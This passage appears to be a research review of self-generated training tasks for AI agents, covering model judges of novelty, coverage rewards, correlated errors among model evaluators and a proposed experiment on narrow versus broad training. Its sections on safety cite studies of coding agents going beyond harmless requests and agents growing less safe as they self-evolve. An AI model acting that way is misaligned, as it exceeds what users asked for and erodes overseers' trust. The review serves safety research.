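### More reading and more reasoning

A judge might do better if it could consult earlier work, as OMNI-EPIC's judge does when it sees the ten most similar tasks in its archive. Sternlicht and colleagues gave their judges five abstracts of related papers for each idea. In pairwise comparisons, the abstracts improved some models' results by up to 16 points but helped others little. When other models generated the weaker ideas, the abstracts sometimes made the judgments worse.

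A better search didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than any of the six judges, ran at very high reasoning effort and could search the web without limit. Its macro-F1 was 78, which was 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much.

To find out why, they examined ten cases in which the abstracts had turned GPT-5.4's correct verdict into an incorrect one. In five, it rejected a novel idea. Sometimes it matched each component to a different paper and dismissed the combination, which it had judged novel without the abstracts. In the other five, it accepted a generated idea that it had previously judged to be an ordinary assembly of known parts, because none of the five papers it was shown described the whole assembly.

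A language-model judge could mistake a new task for a familiar one, or the reverse. Suppose an archive contains one task with a ramp and another with a gap, and the proposer combines them. The judge could label the combination familiar because the archive contains both parts, or new because no archived task has both. As with OMNI-EPIC's combined bridges, the right label depends on the agent's skills, which the task descriptions don't show.

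The retrieval prompt may have encouraged the second mistake, because it defined novelty relative to the papers provided. That definition is less misleading for an archive, which contains every earlier task, as long as the search finds the right ones.

More reasoning didn't reliably help either. When the judges rated single ideas, reducing their effort from high to low usually made little difference and lowered scores by at most about 7 points, while GPT-5.4 improved by about 6 points. The instructions sometimes mattered more. When the researchers removed a warning against haphazard combinations of existing methods, every judge got worse at comparing human ideas with generated ones. Many of the generated ideas were probably such combinations, like the integrations that Chen and colleagues often found. A designer who knows a proposer's habits can therefore write a more useful prompt for the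 judge.

### Adding measurements that don't depend on taste

Another approach is to combine the judge with properties that a program can compute. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested this on Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. The study concerns which theorems people find interesting rather than which are new. It is still relevant because OMNI and its successors also rely on a model's judgment of what people find interesting, and Gangloff points out that their designers didn't compare that judgment with what people select.

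Mathlib records such selections in contributors' lists of each file's main results, curators' lists of important theorems, and the names some theorems have acquired. Gangloff measured how often a method ranked a selected theorem above an unselected one from the same field of mathematics, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The measured features included the length of the statement and the proof, the length of the chain of earlier results the proof rested on, and the number of fields it drew from. The judge, an open model from 2024 called Qwen2.5-32B, saw only the statement.

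| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the chain of earlier results | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| All measured features | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Judge | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Features and judge together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

Combining the judge with the features gave the best results in every column. When the judge could also read the proof, it matched the features on two of the three kinds of selection and beat them on the curated lists. Adding the features still improved its results by 1.4 to 4.1 points. Gangloff attributes the judge's lead on curated lists to its knowledge of which results people teach and survey, information that the features did not contain.

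That advantage may not help with an agent's tasks, since there is no established body of work to compare a robot's next exercise with, and knowledge of what people usually teach could even lead the system to choose familiar exercises. The measured features may carry over better. The behavior that solves a task is its closest counterpart to a proof, so a system could record which existing skills the solution uses. It would usually have to train the agent first, which takes a lot of computation. Running the current agent on each proposed task would take less. If the agent succeeded immediately, the task would be familiar even if its description wasn't, but failure wouldn't show whether the task was new or impossible.

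Close variants remained difficult. Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions and generalizations of theorems that people had singled out. The judge picked the original 45% of the time, compared with 26% for guessing. Selecting by the features was right 62% of the time, but only because they included a measure of how well each statement followed from the preceding text, and someone had written that text to lead up to the original. Without that measure, the features did little better than guessing. A repetitive proposer produces many such variants, so a task judge would most need to be accurate on them.

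Definitions were even harder to judge, with the judge ranking the selected item higher only 54.9% of the time. Features available when a definition was written predicted the selection 60.9% of the time, and the amount of later work that used the definition predicted it 67.7% of the time. Some of a definition's value evidently appears only once people have built on it, and the same could be true of an odd task that prepares an agent for many others. A judge could undervalue such a task without these studies detecting it, because their labels come from people who had already recognized the idea or result as worthwhile.

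## Whether outside material and coverage targets restore breadth

A judge can only choose among the tasks it receives, so even a perfect judge can't select a broad set if the proposer writes almost nothing but polynomial problems. Several research groups have therefore tried to change what the proposer writes. Some reward it for writing neglected kinds of task, and others give it a topic, a document or an earlier problem to start from. Their results are evidence on whether designers can correct narrowness in systems that learn from a language model's feedback.

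### Rewarding neglected regions

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) describes Prism, a version of R-Zero that tracks which kinds of mathematics problem the proposer has already covered. Before training starts, Prism embeds about 12,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and uses k-means to divide them into 128 clusters of similar problems, which then stay fixed. It assigns each problem the proposer writes to the cluster with the closest center.

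Prism keeps a running count, n, for each cluster. After every batch it replaces n with 0.99n + 0.01m, where m is the number of new problems in that cluster. The counts carry over from round to round, whereas R-Zero's repetition penalty covers only one batch. The solver also attempts each problem several times, and p is the share of its answers that match the most common one. The difficulty score g(p) is 1 − |p − 0.75|/0.4 if p lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and 0 otherwise. With n̄ as the average count over all clusters, the proposer's reward is

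g(p) · (1 + 5 · exp(−n/n̄)).

| Cluster of the new problem | 75% of answers agree | 50% agree | All agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never visited | 6.00 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Visited as often as average | 2.84 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Visited five times as often | 1.03 | 0.39 | 0 |

A problem of mediocre difficulty in an unvisited cluster thus earns more than twice the reward of an ideally difficult problem in a crowded cluster, though a trivial problem earns no reward in any cluster. Prism also starts each round's proposer as a copy of the latest solver instead of continuing to train the previous proposer.

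Mishra sorted problems from three proposers, all built on Qwen3-4B-Base, into the 128 clusters. The effective numbers below follow from the published entropies.

| Proposer | Clusters reached | Normalized entropy | Effective number | Share in the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 0.71 | 31 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 0.53 | 13 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 0.83 | 56 | 42.4% |

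The comparison with an untrained model, which the other studies of R-Zero lacked, indicates that R-Zero's training made the proposer narrower than the model it started from. Nearly two-fifths of R-Zero's problems fell in a single cluster, and almost all of those involved finding the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another. With a different reward and starting point, training made the same base model's problems much more varied than they were originally, so at least the narrowing added by R-Zero's training was correctable.

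The benefit to the solver is less certain. Prism's solver averaged 52.5 on seven mathematics tests, compared with 49.9 for Mishra's own run of R-Zero, and its lead was largest on the AMC competition problems, at 4.0 points. But Mishra tested the components separately only on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. R-Zero scored 79.6 on it, the coverage reward raised this to 80.5, and both changes together raised it to 81.0, gains of about four and seven problems. The score fell below R-Zero's when the weight on the rarity bonus was set to 1 or 8 instead of 5. The coverage reward also comes with a new difficulty target, whereas R-Zero gives the highest reward at 50% agreement, so even the small gain might not come from breadth.

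### Who draws the map

Mishra's choices of dataset, embedding model and number of clusters determine what counts as neglected. K-means tends to place more clusters where there are more examples, so a subject that fills much of MATH probably gets several clusters and several chances at a bonus. Spreading tasks evenly over the clusters then partly reproduces what MATH's compilers emphasized.

Prism has no category for problems unlike anything in MATH. It assigns each one to the nearest cluster, however distant, and gives it that cluster's bonus. Prism also doesn't reward problems for combining skills from different clusters, as Mishra acknowledges.

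The same embedding model set the rewards and measured the result, so a different embedding model might find a smaller improvement. Clusters often but not always match mathematical topics, and giving a problem a new story could move it to a different cluster even if it needs the same familiar procedure. Mishra's five sample problems appear to need different procedures, since they cover geometry, counting, algebra, remainders and coins. But the counting problem is the same question about the letters of "MATHEMATICS" that Li and colleagues found R-Zero's proposer repeating. Prism may cover more clusters and still draw on the same familiar problems within each.

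### Assigning a topic

Designers can also set the subject before the proposer writes anything. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to call software tools, such as a function that books a flight. For each task, the system draws one of 32 subject areas, a format (a single request or a short conversation), the number of tools on offer, and the number of correct calls. The proposer must then write a request, a menu of tools and the right answer to match. The researchers wrote the list of areas and weighted them equally, so each comes up in about one task in 32, regardless of which areas the model would choose on its own.

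The average score of a solver built on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 24.9 to 47.8 across five tests. Acikgoz and colleagues report that proposers write repetitive tasks without such specifications, but none of the four variants in their ablation removes them. One variant keeps the proposer untrained, and its solver still achieved 73% of the full gain. The specifications could account for much of that, or the solver might have learned nearly as well from the tasks the untrained proposer would have written without them.

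The 32 areas are also subjects, and may not correspond to different skills. Ordering food and checking the weather can both mean picking one function and copying two values from the request. Under the sampling rules, 72% of the specifications require a single request with one correct call. Tool-R0 therefore guarantees a spread of subjects, but the variety in task structure depends on a few numbers that the researchers set by hand.

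### Supplying documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a passage from one of 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical and half general, and has it write a question whose answer is in the passage. The same model, acting as the solver, must then answer without the passage. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score over eleven tests rose from 35.8 to 44.9 with this method and to 39.5 under R-Zero.

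In an ablation, training reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Better answers could explain the whole difference, because the documents supply correct answers as well as subjects, while the solver in R-Zero trains on majority answers that grow less accurate over time. Comparing 20,000 documents with a few hundred would test the effect of variety alone, because the answers would be equally reliable.

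SPICE's published figures also need checking. Its score without documents, 40.7, is the same as that of Absolute Zero, a rival system. A separate ablation is supposed to change only SPICE's reward, but the row for Absolute Zero's reward has the same scores as the full Absolute Zero system on all eleven tests. If the run without documents is also Absolute Zero, it differed from SPICE in much more than the lack of documents.

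A third comparison varied the kind of document. These averages are recalculated from the individual tests:

| Documents | Seven mathematics tests | Four general tests | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 |
| Mathematics only | 53.6 | 29.8 | 45.0 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the mixture works best overall, but their figure of 43.2 for mathematics alone doesn't match their own test scores. With the corrected figure, the documents still clearly influence what the solver learns. The broader collection shifted some of the improvement from mathematics to other subjects without raising the total.

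A document doesn't determine what kind of question the proposer will generate. From one passage about the solar system, an early proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. A later one generated a question about the distance between a fictional alien moon and its star, which requires comparing ratios. A proposer that favored ratio problems could generate them about the solar system, recipes and maps, and a measure based on wording would count these as three very different tasks even though all are ratio problems.

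### Starting from earlier work

Variety can also come from the system's own history. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, trained a language model on planning problems, such as how much of each product a factory should make. The proposer receives some of its earlier problems and writes a new one as a story, a mathematical model and code. An established optimization program then tries to solve the mathematical model. This step catches impossible problems and supplies answers to the others.

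To keep the stored problems varied, the system limits how many can share a signature, which consists of the problem type, the number of variables, the number of constraints, and whether the goal is to minimize or maximize. The signature doesn't include the story, so a problem moved from a factory to a hospital doesn't count as new. A diet problem with a sixth food added does count as new, because the food adds a variable, even though the method of solving it stays the same.

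Removing the stored problems lowered the average score on six tests from 81.6 to 72.9, the largest drop among these ablations of a source of variety. However, the problems served both as examples for the proposer and as 20% of the solver's training set. Jiang, Wu and colleagues removed both uses at once, so the result doesn't show that the examples broadened the proposer's choices. The examples also weren't outside material, because the first round had none and the model wrote all the later ones.

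*Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025) introduces ExIt, a method that turns a model's attempted solutions into new tasks by saving them and later having the model improve them. It favors starting points from which the model sometimes does well and sometimes badly. Occasionally the prompt also asks for a substantially different approach. ExIt can also scale each learning update by how far a solution's embedding lies from the average of its group, which strengthens both the reward for an unusual success and the penalty for an unusual failure.

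In one of their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model couldn't learn a machine-learning competition task called "random-acts-of-pizza" by training on it alone, but did learn it when it trained on two other competition tasks at the same time. People had written all three tasks, so the result is evidence that variety helps in general, but not that half-finished solutions can supply it. Those solutions give the model more starting points, and repairing a bad solution may well be a separate skill, but the underlying problems still come from a list that people supplied.

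### Asking for variety

Prompting a model to be less predictable takes far fewer resources, but Schaeffer and colleagues' strongest prompts didn't clearly add new ideas. Zhong and colleagues' parallel agents covered more research tasks when they could see one another's work, although the assigned topics accounted for more than half of the total increase. On this evidence, adding new content to the prompt broadens proposals more than asking for originality does.

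### What breadth costs

Unfamiliar tasks are more likely to be defective, and finding the defects takes extra computation. SPICE allows up to 1,024 attempts to get a valid question from a passage. Tool-R0 generates 10,000 candidates for every 2,000 it keeps, although it discards some only because they are duplicates or would upset the mix of difficulty. Prism's bookkeeping adds only 2.4 minutes to a 145-minute round, but Prism has no outside source of answers, so it relies on the solver's majority answer. That answer is probably least reliable on the kinds of problem the solver has seldom practiced, which earn the largest bonus. Mishra suspects that the highest bonus weight led the proposer to favor obscure clusters over good problems.

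More variety also gives overseers more to review. At 300 tasks for each cluster reached, they would have to read 19,500 of R-Zero's problems and 32,100 of Prism's. A written list of subjects partly offsets this, because overseers can read Tool-R0's 32 areas before training begins and remove any they don't want. To screen 20,000 documents in the same way, they would have to read the documents.

### What comes within reach

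A coverage reward can only reinforce kinds of problems that the proposer already generates occasionally, because a kind that never appears in training is never rewarded. Prism's main effect is therefore likely to be spreading problems more evenly across the kinds the model could already produce.

Specifications don't depend on what the proposer writes. If a model on its own would choose insurance once in 10,000 tasks, Tool-R0 raises that to once in 32, about 300 times as often. This makes it practical to cover neglected subjects, but only those on the list, and the model still chooses the task within each subject. Documents could add more subjects, because a large collection contains some that nobody thought to list. A system can also build on earlier problems and partial solutions to move away from its starting point in small steps, although the same model chooses every step.

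Even Prism's 18 additional clusters may have been within the untrained model's range, because Mishra counted clusters in a limited sample. The size of R-Zero's largest cluster suggests that its sample held roughly 2,500 problems. If the untrained model's sample was similar, a cluster that makes up one in 2,500 of its problems had a 37% chance of not appearing. Drawing 100,000 problems from the untrained model would help to settle this. If they filled all the clusters that Prism reached, then Prism only evened out the model's existing range. Any clusters that stayed empty would be good candidates for task families that the model could produce only after training.

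## Whether narrow task sets miss failures

Broad task sets take more computation and review, so for safety they are worth using only if narrow sets miss failures. The most direct test would be to train one agent on a narrow set of self-chosen tasks and a copy of it on a broad set, then compare how safely the two behave on tasks from neither set. A limited search found no study that did this, so the available evidence is indirect.

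### Safety transfers less well than skill

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They trained a small language model to imitate GPT-5.2 at managing customer records in a simulated web browser. In one version GPT-5.2 followed safety requirements, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and in the other it ignored them. They ran a similar comparison with a simulated quadcopter. The table shows how far each student's actions differed from its teacher's, using a different scale for each setting.

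| Setting and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records, safe teacher | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records, unsafe teacher | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Quadcopter, teacher avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 145 |
| Quadcopter, teacher withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Quadcopter, unsafe teacher | 0.33 | 24.8 |

With customer records, the students learned the training tasks about equally well from either teacher, but on new tasks the error rose by 9.5 points with the safe teacher and 1.2 points with the unsafe one.

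Slutzky and colleagues argue that when a task changes, the safe way to do it changes more sharply than the way that ignores safety. If a quadcopter's target moves a meter to the left, the direct route barely changes, but a route around a forbidden zone may have to switch sides. They prove a version of this for a simple class of control problems, although their bound doesn't guarantee a difference in every case.

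This supports the fear of unseen hazards, because an agent could complete an unfamiliar task competently but unsafely. But the researchers chose the tasks and never varied the number of task types, so the results don't show that broader training would have closed the gap. The error also measures departures from the teacher, some of which may be harmless.

### Errors that models share

In an automated loop, one model may propose a task, another judge it, and a third evaluate the agent's work. Their agreement is reassuring only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

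Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have given 12.7% and 33%. More accurate models shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for models having the same developer. However, random choice is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone.

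Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the average probability that two models give the same answer, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so c_exp is 0.653. If they agree on 80% of questions, κ is 0.42. A κ of 0 would mean they agree no more than independent models do.

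Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate a model was, the more its mistakes resembled those of equally accurate models from other developers. They also had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-text answers from 39 models. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them (average correlation 0.84), and the correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen had scored 10 points lower on the multiple-choice version. These correlations don't prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

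Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of judges is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

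When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent. By the same measure, Kohli found that human annotators were worth 5.79 effective judges, so ambiguous sentences probably don't explain all of the overlap in errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten judges worth 3.51 independent ones.

Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of an agent's failures. If their misses were independent, they would both miss the same 4% of failures. With Kohli's average correlation, they would both miss the same 10% or so, so adding the second evaluator would still halve the number of missed failures.

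All these figures concern answers to questions that someone had already asked, so even frequent agreement between a judge and an evaluator provides no evidence about tasks that the proposer never wrote. Because models often give similar answers to open-ended requests, they may well omit the same tasks too, but these studies didn't measure omissions.

An evaluator can also overlook a hazard in a task it does see. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that models given a specific job left out safety-critical information they would otherwise have mentioned. In medical scenarios, a separate open-ended review led models to mention it again, but raised false alarms in 3 of 24 cases that contained no additional critical finding. Checking whether a box was pushed successfully is a similarly specific job, so an open-ended review might help there too.

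### When a model chooses the tests

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune describe a system much like OMNI-EPIC, except that it uses the tasks to test a model rather than train one. The proposer writes instructions and a scoring method for each task, and the model being tested attempts the tasks that pass a novelty check.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, which a clustering algorithm sorted into 25 groups, including logic puzzles, debugging and legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a riddle with 17 clues but made a mistake in a sequence of three arithmetic operations. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize them, and replace "dog" with "cat", it skipped the replacement.

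Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores matched human verdicts fairly well (F1 = 0.86), but the scoring tended to accept wrong answers and was less reliable on the hardest tasks, so it would have hidden some failures.

When Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed tasks for GPT-4o, the system produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. They covered most of the areas that GPT-4o had explored as proposer and some that it had not, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by sound. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as proposer had produced consistent collections of tasks, so another run would probably not have filled these gaps. This is good evidence that a proposer can consistently miss some kinds of task and that another model can find some of them.

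The totals may overstate the difference because each proposer judged the novelty of its own tasks. Claude kept 57% of its proposals, while GPT-4o kept 27%. Claude may have written more varied tasks, or it may have judged them more leniently.

New subjects don't necessarily reveal new kinds of failure. In one task that Claude proposed, GPT-4o had to build a cipher from color words but used animal names. This was a failure to follow an instruction, much like forgetting to replace "dog" with "cat". Lu and colleagues didn't count how many kinds of failure each proposer revealed. Most of the tasks they describe tested ability, not safety.

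### Whether broader tests reveal more failures

In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied what three sets of safety tests for agents had left out. They converted the existing tests into short rules that would prevent the failures those tests exposed, and added the rules to the agent's instructions. They then had a language model write 500 new tests. The model listed 25 types of interaction between the agent and its tools, then wrote 20 tests of each type with different users and situations.

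Across 12 simulated environments, the existing tests reportedly failed to cover more than 20% of unsafe behaviors. Having a model write 500 tests directly was less effective than having it list types of interaction first. This suggests that planning for breadth exposes failures that a model would otherwise miss.

An unsafe result counted as uncovered if the agent still failed with the rules in place. But an agent can also fail by ignoring a relevant rule, and the main comparison used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini. Chen, Yan and colleagues classified about 11% of the patterns they found as new, which may be a better estimate of how many kinds of failure the existing tests had missed.

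*Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) measures coverage more directly, by counting the safety-critical functions that the tests use. Tests written by a language model alone missed 20% of these functions in a smart-home system, while a generator guided by formal logic covered all the safety-critical functions in every domain. This count shows that hazards can go untested, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would have failed.

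*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) reports a small experiment in which breadth helped only slightly. Yadav introduced seven defects, one at a time, into an airline's customer-service agent and tested whether sets of 30 conversations detected them. A set of only routine conversations detected none. Twenty randomly drawn mixed sets, which included unusual requests, made 6 detections out of a possible 140. Five of the six were of the same defect, which made the agent transfer every customer to a human, and 15 of the 20 sets missed even that one.

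*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) gives stronger support for variety. With the same number of conversations, varying the simulated user's replies exposed failures in more tasks than repeating the conversations. But the researchers counted tasks with at least one failure rather than distinct weaknesses, and the same weakness could have caused failures in several tasks.

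### What a restricted set makes easier to see

Yadav's experiment also shows how a broad set can obscure a failure. A defect that affects b of the tests an agent used to pass can lower its pass rate over N tests by at most b/N. One defect removed the agent's tool for canceling reservations. In a set of 50 hand-written tests, the agent had passed only three that required this tool, so its pass rate could fall by at most 6 percentage points.

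The altered agent failed all three, yet its total score rose from 25 to 27 because its results on unrelated tests happened to improve. On the seven tests that involved the tool, its pass rate fell by 43 percentage points. In repeated runs, the drop was closer to 14 points, but the altered agent failed all 21 attempts. Someone who relied on the overall score would have recorded an improvement, even though the results on those seven tests were enough to reveal the fault.

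This supports the argument that a short list of task families is easier to oversee. However, reporting a broad set's results by family would give overseers the same information, if every family had enough tests.

Behavior on familiar task families can also be fairly predictable. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), families of puzzles that were easy for a model after a little training often stayed easy after more, and hard ones often stayed hard. But sometimes accuracy on a family fell as the model saw more examples. Slutzky and colleagues' students imitated safe behavior much better on training tasks than on new ones. Neither study measured how well human overseers could predict an agent's behavior after narrow or broad training.

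### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar behavior

A model can respond to a familiar request in an unexpected way. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes tests of whether coding agents go beyond what a harmless request calls for. Experts based the starting scenarios on documented types of failure, including some from deployed agents. The developers screened out near-duplicates, which would make the tests appear broader than they are.

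An agent's behavior can also change as it learns. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated, and that the decline grew as training continued. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had changed through experience failed safety tests in 32% of 3,435 attempts, compared with 24% for the original agents. The researchers searched for situations that might cause failures, so these rates don't show how often failures would occur in ordinary use. Neither study compared narrow with broad training.

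### An experiment that would settle the matter

To test whether narrow task sets make failures more common or harder to foresee, researchers could start with identical agents and give each the same number of training tasks. They would define 60 task families by the skills and hazards involved, and reserve 20 for testing. The same language model would write every training task.

| Group | Families in training | Who chooses the families |
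|---|---|---|
| Proposer's choice | However many the proposer settles on, perhaps 10 | The proposer |
| Random narrow | The same number as above | Researchers, at random |
| Broad | All 40 available | Researchers, with equal shares |
| Untrained | None | Nobody |

A pilot would first have to check that the proposer chooses a narrow set of tasks, because otherwise the experiment would not test narrowness. The random narrow group would separate the effect of having few families from the effect of the proposer's preferences. Keeping the total number of tasks constant would avoid confusing the effect of breadth with the effect of more training data. The abstract-reasoning study varied training from 60 to 193 families with 50 examples each, so its broadest training set was also more than three times as large as its narrowest.

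The researchers would have to reject any training task from the 20 reserved families, even if the proposer gave it a new story. Every reserved test would contain a hazard that the agent could avoid while still completing the task, so the tests would produce enough evidence about hazards that might otherwise appear only once in thousands of tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* offers a partial precedent. It let agents learn from harmless household tasks and then tested them on separate, harmful instructions.

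The main outcome would be the rate of unsafe actions on the reserved families. Researchers would also need to record how often the agents completed the tasks, because an agent that does nothing may look safe. They should count harmful incidents during training too, since narrow training is supposed to reduce those.

Before the final tests, overseers would read the training records and predict each agent's rate of unsafe behavior on the task families it practiced and on the reserved ones. Their errors would show whether narrow training makes behavior easier to predict, and whether it gives overseers false confidence about other tasks.

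Programs could detect collisions or deleted files, and people who don't know which group an agent belongs to could review a sample of the records. Both are necessary, since programs that checked only the final state in Yadav's experiment often missed the defect that transferred every customer to a human. They missed it because doing nothing sometimes left the records in the correct state.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10% rates of unsafe behavior at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 435 independent tests per group. But tests of the same trained agent aren't independent, because one training run may produce an unusually careful or careless agent. With m tests per run and a correlation of ρ between results from the same run, the required number of tests grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

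With 200 tests per run, ten from each reserved family, and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is about 11, and each trained group would need about 24 training runs. Increasing the tests to 1,000 per run would only reduce this to 23, so the researchers should use extra computation for more runs. If the correlation were 0.02, 11 runs with 200 tests each would be enough, and the pilot could estimate the actual correlation. Even 11 runs is more than twice the number of trained runs in OMNI-EPIC's largest comparison, so text-based agents would be a more practical starting point than robots.

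If the agents trained on the proposer's choices were less safe on the reserved families than the broad group, at similar completion rates, narrowness would have affected their behavior. If the two groups were equally safe but overseers predicted the narrow group's behavior less accurately, narrowness would have hidden failures without causing them. If overseers predicted both groups accurately and narrow training produced fewer incidents, the results would support the view that narrow agents are safer. If the random narrow group did much better than the group whose proposer chose freely, the proposer's preferences would be causing more of the harm than the small number of families. Designers could then reduce the harm by choosing a few families themselves.
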